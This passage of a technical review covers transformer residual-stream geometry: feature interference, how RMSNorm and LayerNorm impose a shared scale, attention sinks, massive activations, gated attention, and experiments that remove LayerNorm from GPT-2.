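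Some of this geometry may come from the autoencoders. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that the cosines in standard dictionaries peak sharply at zero and attributes this to the method's bias toward nearly orthogonal directions. Its alternative method can keep closely aligned features if they are not active together. Counting dictionary entries can also overstate the number of features, because an autoencoder can use many directions for a single curved feature, like the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses this possibility but leaves open how common it is in practice.

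### Interference with the best readers

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measure dictionaries in a way that does not depend on the spectrum. They give each feature the linear reader that minimizes the total squared interference from all other features while keeping its own signal at 1. If the columns $\varphi_i$ of a matrix Φ are the F feature directions, this minimum is

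$$\frac{1}{h_i} - 1, \qquad h_i = \varphi_i^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\varphi_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{F} h_i = d.$$

Stretching or squeezing the space changes the spectrum and the angles but leaves every $h_i$ the same. So an uneven spectrum does no harm by itself if the readers can adapt to it and there is no other noise. Interference is lowest when all the $h_i$ equal d/F.

With 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, each $h_i$ would then be 1/8, and the squared interference from the 32,767 other features would add up to 7, so the typical interference from each would be 0.0146. With 50 active features of equal strength and random signs, the total interference would be about a tenth of the signal. However many more features were added to the dictionary, the typical interference per feature would not exceed 0.0156.

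Borobia and colleagues computed the average squared interference for 40 released matrices, described in their abstract as 24 autoencoder dictionaries and 16 feed-forward output matrices. It was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum, while random directions came within 0.05% of it. Autoencoders for a randomly initialized copy of the same model were also close to the minimum, so the excess reflects something the model learned. Spreading the directions evenly over about 17% fewer dimensions would produce an excess of 20%. Interference can be worse for individual features. In every matrix, at least one feature became unrecoverable in the worst case with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random arrangement.

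Losing dimensions matters much less by this measure. When a dictionary is much larger than d, the squared interference from s active features is roughly s/d, so losing 40% of the dimensions means that 40% fewer features can be active together at the same level of interference. The size of the dictionary hardly matters. The 300-fold loss applies only if the overlap between every pair of features has to stay below a fixed ε. A language model probably needs a requirement between these two, because it can tolerate a few large overlaps between features that rarely occur together, but not between features that it often has to distinguish.

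## How normalization makes features share one scale

Features with orthogonal directions don't interfere with each other in a plain dot product, but they do once a normalization layer has rescaled the vector. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, show how this happens in pre-norm transformers. Suppose the residual stream of a token is the sum of two orthogonal components, $x = x_A + x_B$, where A encodes the token's position and B its identity. A linear projection $P_A$ recovers $x_A$ exactly from x. But RMSNorm first divides x by its length (apart from a constant factor of √d, left out here), so an attention head receives

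$$P_A\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} = \frac{x_A}{\sqrt{\|x_A\|^2 + \|x_B\|^2}}.$$

If $x_A$ has length 3 and $x_B$ has length 4, the whole vector has length 5 and the readout of A is 0.6. If $x_B$ grows to 8, the readout of A falls to 0.35, although the position has not changed.

Everything in the vector shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between two features of one token stays the same. Comparisons between tokens can change because each token has its own factor. In an attention head, rescaling the query multiplies all the scores by the same factor and preserves their order, but rescaling each key by a different factor can change the order. Suppose a head gives the correct token a score of 1.0 and the runner-up 0.9. If unrelated content makes the correct token's vector 15% longer, its score drops to 0.87, and the runner-up gets the most attention. Menary and colleagues call this switch "circuit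 collapse". A circuit is a set of heads and other components that together carry out a computation.

### What exact independence would cost

For the readout of A never to depend on B, and the readout of B never to depend on A, the length of the whole vector has to stay constant. Its square is

$$\|x\|^2 = \|x_A\|^2 + \|x_B\|^2 + 2\,x_A\cdot x_B.$$

A theorem by Menary and colleagues states that heads can read separate subspaces fully independently only if the subspaces are orthogonal and the component in each one has a fixed length. The possible values in each subspace then form a sphere.

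Fixing the length of the vector's component in each subspace removes one degree of freedom per subspace. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions split into 64 subspaces of 64 dimensions loses 64 degrees of freedom, or 1.6%. Split into 2,048 subspaces of two dimensions, it loses half. A one-dimensional subspace keeps only two values, +c and −c, so a feature with its own direction could be on or off but could not vary in strength. Exact independence also rules out superposition, because a stream of d dimensions has room for at most d orthogonal subspaces.

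The theorem assumes that heads read linearly, that the contents of the subspaces vary independently, and that the independence must be exact. The proof also assumes that the terms of the squared length can't compensate for each other, which is not generally true. Take a vector with the coordinates

$$x = \left(a,\; b,\; \sqrt{R^2 - a^2 - b^2}\right).$$

The vector's length is always R, so the normalized readouts of a and b are a/R and b/R. These readouts are fully independent even though neither a nor b has a fixed size. This uses one coordinate for the whole vector, no matter how many subspaces it has.

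A model's blocks would have to compute the compensating coordinate, but a large constant coordinate has nearly the same effect. If the vector in the first example also has a constant coordinate of 30, its length is 30.4 when $x_B$ has length 4 and 31.2 when $x_B$ has length 8. This increase in $x_B$ then lowers the readout of A by 2.5% instead of 41%. The constant also makes the signal smaller, but larger reading weights can make up for that. A large constant may therefore reduce how much a change in one feature affects the readout of another through the vector's length.

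### Experiments with addition

Menary and colleagues trained small transformers to add and subtract two- or three-digit integers to see how closely trained models follow the predicted structure. The main model had 10 layers and 512 coordinates. They compared pre-norm with QKV-Norm, which normalizes each head's queries, keys and values after the projections that produce them. In QKV-Norm, a head can discard the unrelated subspaces before normalization.

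| Integers in each sum | Accuracy per character, pre-norm | Accuracy per character, QKV-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 6, as in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 7 to 9 | 66.7% | 46.8% |

In theory, QKV-Norm removes the need for orthogonal spheres, but it generalized worse than the pre-norm model to sums of other lengths. The figures appear to come from one training run per design, so part of the gap may be due to chance. The QKV-Norm model also relied much less on attention concentrated on a single token, so the two models differ in more than interference. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the shared vector length limited the pre-norm model.

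In the pre-norm model, 90% of the vectors that a head attended to had lengths within 20% of their median. The range was about 30% in the worst of three models. The lengths generally varied more with QKV-Norm. These results agree with the theorem but are weak evidence for it, because vectors with many independent components have similar lengths anyway.

Menary and colleagues then multiplied the lengths of queries and keys by random noise. They looked at heads that gave one token at least 95% of their attention. In the main model, 1% of these attention patterns switched to another token when the noise level was 11%. In two other models, the same share switched at 7.5% and 5.5%. If these levels are root mean squares, as in their accuracy test, uniform noise of 11% changes lengths by up to 19% in either direction, which is about as much as they vary naturally. In that case, even if all the natural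 variation in the main model were interference, it would redirect only about 1% of these concentrated attention patterns.

Accuracy was much more sensitive, falling by 10% or more with 1% noise in the queries, keys and values of all layers, mostly because of heads that spread their attention over several tokens. This noise was independent for each vector, whereas a real change in the length of a token's vector multiplies its keys and values in every head by the same factor, which may do more or less damage. Menary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly observe interference between subspaces.

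### One feature among a hundred

Most of the interference in the first example comes from having only two components. With 100 orthogonal components of length 1, doubling one raises the vector's squared length from 100 to 103 and its length by about 1.5%, so the other readouts fall by only about 1.5%.

The participation ratio determines how stable the length is more generally. If x has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variances $\lambda_i$ along its principal components, its squared length has mean $\sum_i\lambda_i$ and variance $2\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. Taking the square root halves the relative spread, so when the participation ratio is not too small,

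$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of } \|x\|}{\text{mean of } \|x\|} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,\text{PR}}}.$$

A participation ratio of 1,000 gives a spread of 2.2%, and a participation ratio of 10 gives 22%.

A high-variance coordinate therefore does more harm with normalization than without it. Suppose again that 999 coordinates have variance 1 and one has variance 10,000. A block can read another feature without reading the high-variance coordinate, but that coordinate still changes the vector's length, which normalization divides by. The length is about 32 when the coordinate is 0 and about 105 when it is 100, so the readout of every other feature varies more than threefold. If the coordinate is instead 100 for every token, the length stays close to 105.

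In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Nelson Guda (2026) found that the length of the residual stream in seven language models, with 2,304 to 8,192 coordinates, varied by only 2.3% to 3.6% across 40 prompts. The spread fell roughly as 1/√d, as it would if wider models had proportionally more independent components. But the differences between these prompts had a participation ratio of only about 4. If they made up the whole vector, its length would vary by about 35%, so most of the length must come from something all the prompts share. This shared part acts like the constant coordinate of 30 and may explain the stability. Guda's prompts all asked for a one-word answer, so more varied text could produce a larger spread.

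The argument from many small features fails when only a few are active or when features grow together, and a spike token is the extreme case. With ten equal components, doubling one makes the vector 14% longer. If 50 of 100 equal components double at once, normalization reduces the readouts of the other 50 by 37%.

Even a 1.5% change in the relative length of two tokens' vectors can reverse the order of their attention scores if those scores are almost the same. For example, when two keys of equal length are 10 degrees apart and the query points exactly along one of them, their scores differ by 1.5%.

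### Using the length to control confidence

Language models can also use the shared scale to adjust how certain their predictions are. In GPT-2, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identified final-layer neurons that have large output weights but hardly affect which next token is most likely. Activating one of these entropy neurons makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the token scores shrink. This makes the prediction less certain but keeps the tokens in the same order. For example, if the best token's score leads the second-best by 2, the best token is 7.4 times as likely. When the vector becomes 50% longer, the lead falls to 1.33 and the ratio to 3.8.

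These neurons write to directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2's unembedding matrix drop almost to zero after about the 755th of 768, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely to the remaining dozen or so directions. This drop may also explain why Carlini and colleagues' method counted only 757 dimensions in a model with 768 coordinates. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a similar sparse autoencoder feature that strongly affects the model's uncertainty, apparently through RMSNorm. Some other features in the same weak directions had almost no effect.

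The shared scale complicates experiments that remove part of a model. Removing an attention head's output often makes the residual vector shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this makes up for a significant part of the head's lost effect on the prediction. The experiment can therefore underestimate the head's direct contribution unless the researcher holds the divisor fixed.

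Because normalization removes the residual stream vector's length from every block's input, a block can't adjust the size of its output to that length. An output of length 1, perpendicular to the residual stream vector, turns a vector of length 10 by almost 6 degrees but a vector of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) considers this missing information as a possible cause of the corrections that layers make to the previous layer's output, but concludes that it cannot fully explain them.

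### How rescaling can keep tokens apart

Discarding the length also helps keep the computation stable, because it limits the size of a block's input however large the residual stream becomes. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) uses this property of LayerNorm. The limit does not by itself preserve the differences between tokens.

Attention tends to remove those differences because it replaces each token's vector with a weighted average. In a network made only of attention layers, repeated averaging pulls all the tokens toward one vector, an effect called rank collapse. Dong and colleagues had conjectured that LayerNorm does nothing to prevent it. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, prove that whether LayerNorm prevents rank collapse depends on the value matrix, which transforms the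 vectors as attention averages them. They study LayerNorm without mean subtraction, which is the same as RMSNorm.

If the value matrices are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect the vectors, the tokens can collapse exponentially fast despite normalization. Wu and colleagues also construct a case with two tokens in two dimensions where normalization prevents collapse. The first token attends only to itself and settles at (0, 1). The second attends equally to both tokens, and the value matrix maps (u, v) to (u, 2u + v).

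Suppose the second token is at (−0.5, −0.866). Its average with the first token is (−0.25, 0.067), which the value matrix maps to (−0.25, −0.433), a vector with the second token's original direction but half its length. Normalization restores the length, so the second token stays where it is, 150 degrees from the first. Without normalization, the second token becomes too short to offset the first token in the average, and repeated steps bring it to (0, 1) as well.

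For longer texts, Wu and colleagues prove that suitable weights give stable states of every rank from one to the maximum, where the rank is the number of linearly independent token vectors. They also prove that many inputs then avoid collapse. These proofs show that such weights exist when the model uses normalization, but not that training finds them. The theory also leaves out feed-forward blocks and the residual connection, which can prevent collapse on their own.

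In experiments on 128-token Wikipedia passages, adding LayerNorm alone stopped the collapse in an untrained attention-only version of BERT. In the trained version, LayerNorm stopped it only in combination with other components. In complete BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models, the token vectors stayed at full rank in every layer, while the average absolute cosine similarity between them increased. Token vectors can therefore have full rank even when they lie in a narrow cone. But full rank for 128 tokens requires only 128 dimensions, so it does not show that a model uses all the coordinates of its residual stream.

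*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) describes another benefit of equal lengths. Suppose the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2) surround a fourth key at (0.5, 0.5). No query can give the fourth key the highest score. The query (1, 1), for example, gives it 1 and gives two of the others 2. After all the keys are rescaled to length 1, the same query gives the fourth key 1.41 and those two 1. In general, if the keys are distinct and all have length 1, a query that points in the same direction as one of them gives that key the highest score.

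Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with only eight coordinates. Without rescaling, 32% to 51% of the keys in each layer could never receive the highest attention score. When the model used rescaling, every key could receive the highest score, and the loss was lower. The researchers expect the benefit to be small in large models because, in many dimensions, a key rarely lies in the space enclosed by the others.

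The guarantee also applies to the vectors before a head projects them. If a head reads only 128 of 4,096 dimensions, its projected keys can have very different lengths, and some may again be impossible to select. Normalizing the keys after projection, as QKV-Norm does, would restore the guarantee for each head.

### The direction LayerNorm removes

The direction that LayerNorm removes is the all-ones direction only until it applies the learned gains γ and the bias β. *Dead Directions* (2026) shows that the gains determine where the missing direction lies in the output. Since the coordinates sum to zero before that step, the output y always satisfies

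$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i - \beta_i}{\gamma_i} = 0,$$

provided no gain is zero. The output never varies along the direction $(1/\gamma_1, \dots, 1/\gamma_d)$, whatever the text.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the fact that LayerNorm is equivalent to subtracting a vector's mean and then applying RMSNorm. The preceding linear layers can do this subtraction, so a LayerNorm model is equivalent to an RMSNorm model that never writes along the all-ones direction. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and losing one dimension out of 4,096 lowers the exponent by about 0.02%.

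The missing direction can even be useful, because a query along it gives every key a score of zero and the head then attends to all tokens equally. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find the most common token in a sequence, a task for which equal attention is ideal. Without the subtraction, the model still learned the task but needed three times as many training steps.

### Gains that suppress an outlier

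The learned gains can change the block's input much more than the subtraction does. Suppose one of 1,000 coordinates has the value 100 and the others have a typical size of 1. RMSNorm divides them all by about 3.3, which leaves the outlier at about 30 and the others at about 0.3. A gain of 0.01 for the outlier and 1 for the rest then brings all 1,000 coordinates to about 0.3. The outlier no longer dominates the block's input, but the other coordinates are still 3.3 times smaller than they were before normalization, because RMSNorm applies the gains after the division.

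*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes this arrangement in trained models. Outlier coordinates control the scale of the others through RMSNorm, and small gains then suppress the outliers. At the same layer, the participation ratio can therefore be low in the residual stream and much higher in the input to the next block. Gains can also enlarge coordinates, as they do just before the spike forms in Qwen3-4B.

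Each gain scales one coordinate, so it can suppress an outlier direction without affecting directions orthogonal to it only if the outlier lies along a coordinate axis. This may be one reason the outliers returned in Kaul and colleagues' experiments when each coordinate had its own gain. The gains don't add dimensions for features, and they remove one only if a gain is zero or so small that rounding errors hide the signal.

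## Models trained with different normalization, gating or residual paths

Setting massive activations to zero breaks trained models such as Llama 2. But the weights of these models adapted to those activations during training, so a model trained in another way might work without them. The direct test is to train models that differ only in their normalization, attention or residual path.

### Four ways to normalize a 7-billion-parameter model

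Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates on the same data and varied only the normalization. They state a budget of 100 billion tokens, although the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. The sink ratio is again the share of heads that give one early token more than 30% of their attention.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
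|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra norm at each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The design with an extra norm, also called sandwich normalization, changes the update of the residual stream to

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(f(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x))\big),$$

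where f is the attention or feed-forward block. No coordinate of a block's output can then exceed √4,096 = 64 times its gain. With gains of 1, at least nine blocks would have to write to the same coordinate to bring it to 520.

DynamicTanh replaces each coordinate $x_i$ with $\tanh(\alpha x_i)$, where α is a learned number, and does not divide by the vector's length. If α is 0.5, an ordinary coordinate of 0.5 becomes 0.24, while coordinates of 10 and 2,400 both become almost exactly 1, so increasing a coordinate beyond 10 has almost no effect. Under RMSNorm, by contrast, a value of 2,400 makes all the other coordinates much smaller.

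A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore form attention sinks and predict well without massive activations. The three alternatives have slightly lower perplexity, but the largest difference, from 10.1 to 9.8, is only 0.03 in loss. With one figure per design, these differences could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues found that attention in the DynamicTanh model still uses the first token as a stable reference point, by some means other than a spike.

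From the value of 92, they conclude that models produce spikes mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible explanation is that training avoids spikes in that model because they would disrupt the feed-forward blocks and value projections. These read the residual stream without normalization, so a coordinate of 2,400 would reach them at full size.

The size of the largest activation also doesn't determine its share of the vector's squared length, which depends on the other coordinates too. If the other 4,095 coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, a value of 520 still holds 99.6% of the squared length, and RMSNorm would turn the token into a nearly constant vector. If their typical size is 5, the share is 73%. Sun and colleagues report the largest value but not the typical one, so the sandwich model could still form its sinks in much the same way as the pre-norm model.

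### Gates that let a head write nothing

A head with nothing relevant to read usually puts its attention on a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads a more direct way to write nothing. They multiplied each head's output o by a gate,

$$o' = o \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(W\tilde x),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the normalized vector of the token that is attending and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid returns numbers between 0 and 1, and a gate close to 0 silences the head for that token.

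The experiments compared several gates in mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward blocks use only some of their weights for each token. The models had 15 billion parameters, with 2.54 billion active per token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation figures are the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Largest activation | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
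|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per coordinate of each head's output | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Per coordinate, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned constants | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Per coordinate, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

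To remove attention sinks and large activations, the gate must be able to get close to zero. When Qiu and colleagues limited it to values between 0.5 and 1, both remained. The gate must also depend on the attending token and differ between heads, since a head may have useful information to read at one token and none at the next.

Gating the value vectors reduced the largest activation to about an eighth of its size without the gate. Attention on the first token fell by about a third, to 29.7%, although Qiu and colleagues describe this as no reduction in sinks. Chen and colleagues similarly found smaller spikes but persistent sinks when they scaled down short value vectors. A value gate, like this scaling, can weaken the gradients that accumulate at a sink, which may be why it affects the spike more than the sink.

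Sun and colleagues confirmed in their 7-billion-parameter models that gates reduce both attention sinks and massive activations. Separate gates for each coordinate lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202. One gate per token, shared by all heads, lowered the largest activation to 316 but left the sink ratio at 31.2%. Gates with constant values left the sink ratio at about 42% and the largest activation above 1,700. They infer that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate, which the model stops using when it has a real one.

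The effect on prediction was less consistent. Per-coordinate gates lowered the loss by 0.045 in Qiu and colleagues' models but by only about 0.01 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Extra parameters alone don't explain the larger gain. A single gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and works almost as well, while adding 400 million parameters as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964. Smaller outliers can't fully explain it either, because the gate limited to 0.5–1 achieved almost half of the improvement even though the largest activation was still 892.

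Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to nonlinearity. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices combine into a single linear map of rank at most 128, the head's width. A gate between them lets the head compute a wider range of functions. It doesn't let the head write to more dimensions of the residual stream, because the gated output still passes through the same output matrix. It could change how evenly the head uses those 128 dimensions, but perplexity doesn't measure that.

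### Replacing the running sum

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, September 2026) is a pilot study of gates and a change to the residual path in models with about 1 million parameters. Each model had eight layers and a residual stream of 96 coordinates, and learned to find a value hidden in a sequence of symbols.

Adding a gate cut the largest activation, averaged over layers, by 52%, from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention on the first token fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but this difference is inconclusive because the ungated model's value ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three random seeds. The gates had not learned to close after only 1,500 training steps, and their average value was 0.686, far higher than in Qiu and colleagues' successful models.

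The other change was attention residuals, a design from the developers of the Kimi K3 model. Instead of reading one running sum, a layer l chooses among the outputs of earlier groups of layers:

$$h_l = \sum_i \alpha_i b_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(b_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(b_j)\big)}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the summed output of group $i$, or the token's embedding, and $w_l$ is a learned vector. In models that mostly used linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, attention residuals lowered the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9. Attention on the first token hardly changed, from 18.3% to 20.2%.

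As Rizwan and colleagues note, part of this fall follows from the formula, since a weighted average of vectors can't contain a larger value than the vectors do. Neither of the models with linear attention learned the task. They found the hidden value about 6% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. The pilot's results are therefore consistent with the larger studies' finding that spikes can shrink while sinks remain, but they add little evidence about useful language models.

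Changing the training task had a clearer effect. When only the final answer counted toward the loss, the same ungated model put 4.9% of its attention on the first token instead of 31.6%, and its largest activation fell from 74.9 to 26.2. It found the hidden value about equally often either way. Attention sinks and large activations therefore depend on what the model has to predict as well as on its architecture.

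Attention residuals may also let a model keep more information about a token than fits in a single layer's input. The model stores a separate vector for each group of layers, so a later layer can read an early group's output with less interference from the other groups' outputs. Each layer's input still has d coordinates.

### Outliers that move

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, a June 2026 paper by Vemula (2026), reports that large values returned even after a more radical change. Vemula suspected that they arise because the residual stream serves both as working memory and as the source of the final prediction. The experiment therefore gave the model two streams. Every block can write to the scratch stream D or erase from it. The answer stream C only accumulates,

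$$C_l = C_{l-1} + c_l\,P(D_l),$$

where $c_l$ is a gate and P is a learned map that starts as the identity. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from C alone.

Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. The table gives the results for the 290-million-parameter models, which all had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7. The size of a coordinate is its average absolute value over tokens. The last two columns describe the dominant coordinate.

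| Model and stream | Largest coordinate ÷ median coordinate | Share of layers in which it is the largest | Size on first token ÷ average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 28.3 | 92% | 1.01 |
| Normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Two streams, answer stream C | 7.0 | 58% | 3.36 |
| Two streams, stronger penalty on writing to C | 6.3 | 96% | 4.69 |

The answer stream developed a dominant coordinate that was larger on the first token, and a stronger penalty on writing to this stream made the pattern more persistent. Vemula concludes that the model requires massive activations and recreates them in whichever stream it uses for its answer.

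There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. Coordinate 22 dominates both streams, and since P starts as the identity, the answer stream may just receive a copy of the outlier in D. The attention blocks also still read mainly from D through a normalization layer, so if the outlier exists to influence attention, giving the output its own stream doesn't remove the reason for it.

It is also unclear whether these are massive activations. If a coordinate were 1,000 times its usual size on the first token of a 1,000-token text, its size on that token would be about 500 times its average, far above the ratios of 1.01 and 3.36 in the experiment. These look more like outlier dimensions, which are large on many tokens. A massive activation could still exist in another coordinate whose average over tokens was too small for it to be chosen as dominant. Finally, normalizing the queries and keys nearly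 removed the dominant coordinate from the first token without clearly worsening perplexity, which is hard to explain if the coordinate is necessary.

The experiment does show that changing the architecture can move an outlier. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* gives a clearer example with PreAffine, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor just before normalization, so a coordinate of 24 in the residual stream can enter the normalization as 2,400. PreAffine made the outliers in the residual stream smaller, but large values appeared inside the normalization layer, where they could still shrink the other coordinates.

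Another design, GatedNorm, adds a gate that rescales the normalization's output. It reduced both the outliers and the loss, even in models that already had gated attention. The gain farthest from 1 appears to have been 0.73 with GatedNorm, compared with 0.06 with PreAffine and 0.004 in the baseline, so the model no longer had a large value to suppress after normalization. One gate for the whole vector reduced the outliers about as much as separate gates for each coordinate, but left performance close to the baseline. This supports the idea that outliers serve to adjust the vector's overall scale, while the improvement in performance comes from scaling each coordinate separately.

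### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Researchers have also removed normalization from models that already had it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation of each token's vector with a constant $\bar\sigma$, the average over many tokens:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

This function still subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the all-ones direction. But it is linear apart from the constant β, so a large component no longer shrinks the rest of the vector.

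Heimersheim replaced the LayerNorms in GPT-2 small one at a time, training the model briefly after each step, because replacing them all at once damaged it irreparably. The norms before the feed-forward blocks went first, then those before the queries and keys, those before the values, and finally the one before the output. The first token and end-of-text markers had much larger standard deviations, so Heimersheim used a separate constant for them until the end. The whole process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one processor.

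The best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 small that kept LayerNorm and received the same extra training. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the loss was 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

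Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. To keep training stable, they penalized differences between tokens in the standard deviation of the final vector. The Pile figures exclude texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters.

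| Model | OpenWebText, fine-tuned with LayerNorm | OpenWebText, LayerNorm removed | Filtered Pile, original model | Filtered Pile, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

Longer training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of texts. LayerNorm limits the size of the final vector and therefore of the scores, which may protect a model on unusual input.

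In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, but without LayerNorm it stayed between 300 and 500. The penalty favours equal lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it. With a fixed divisor, a first-token vector several times longer than the others would reach every block at its full length. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so the sinks did not depend on the vector's length in this model either.

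Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small made direct logit attribution exact. This method estimates how much an attention head adds to the next token's score, and it treats LayerNorm's divisor as fixed. In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effects. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it must be when the last step is linear. Attribution patching, a fast linear estimate of the effect of replacing an activation inside the network, did not become more accurate, so its errors must come mostly from other nonlinear parts of the transformer.

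The entropy neurons, which normally lower a model's confidence by lengthening the residual vector, stopped working. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the output of any of the three strongest with its average no longer changed the loss. The model also became more confident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

When features share a scale, a growing feature weakens the readout of every other feature. The fixed divisor in these experiments removes that interference. If the interference had done GPT-2 much harm, removing it might have improved the predictions, but the loss rose slightly. This suggests that the shared scale does little harm in GPT-2 and that the model gets some benefit from it. The evidence is limited because the weights were trained with LayerNorm and had only a short time to adapt to the fixed divisor.

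### Training stability

Normalization helps during training, but its position matters. Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters at learning rates of 0.004 and 0.008. Doubling the rate raised the pre-norm model's perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20. At the higher rate, the model reached 7.41 with an extra norm at each block's output and 7.33 with gated attention. In a longer run with larger batches, the ungated pre-norm model diverged at 0.008, while the gated model reached 7.08.

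Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations make training more stable because they reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. This is plausible, since bfloat16 rounds large values coarsely. But an output norm and a gate also limit how much each block can change the residual stream, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from the effect of rounding.

A model can train stably without dividing by the vector's length. The DynamicTanh model trained to a perplexity of 10.0 with a fixed limit on each coordinate of a block's input instead. The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm have no such limit, but their original training relied on normalization, and removing it sometimes caused gradients to explode.

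### Usable dimensions in matched models

Sun and colleagues do not report an effective rank or a count of recovered features for their 7-billion-parameter models, so it is still unclear how these designs affect the number of usable dimensions. The size of the largest activation is a poor substitute for these measurements, because reducing it can raise the measured dimension without making more dimensions available to ordinary tokens.

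The perplexities give a rough limit on how many usable dimensions the alternatives to pre-norm could add. Liu and colleagues found that the part of the loss that depends on a model's width $d$ falls as about $1/d^{0.91}$. If usable dimensions affect the loss in the same way as actual width, and this part of the loss is 0.3 in the pre-norm model, doubling the usable dimensions would lower the loss by about 0.14, and adding 10% would lower it by about 0.025. The alternatives to pre-norm lowered it by 0.01 to 0.03. A large gain in usable dimensions therefore seems unlikely, but a gain of 10% would be hard to distinguish from the other effects of changing the design.

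An output norm could even reduce the usable space in the residual stream. RMSNorm scales every output to the same length before it applies the gains, so a block whose output is close to zero at some token still adds a full-length vector there. If that vector carries no useful information, it adds noise to the readout of other features. A gate inside the attention block can't prevent this when the norm comes after it, because the norm scales the small gated output back up.

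One could measure the effect by collecting the residual streams of the four models on the same text, leaving out the spike tokens, and comparing the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices. Training a sparse autoencoder of the same size on each stream would then show whether a flatter spectrum comes with more features or only with a more even spread of the same features.
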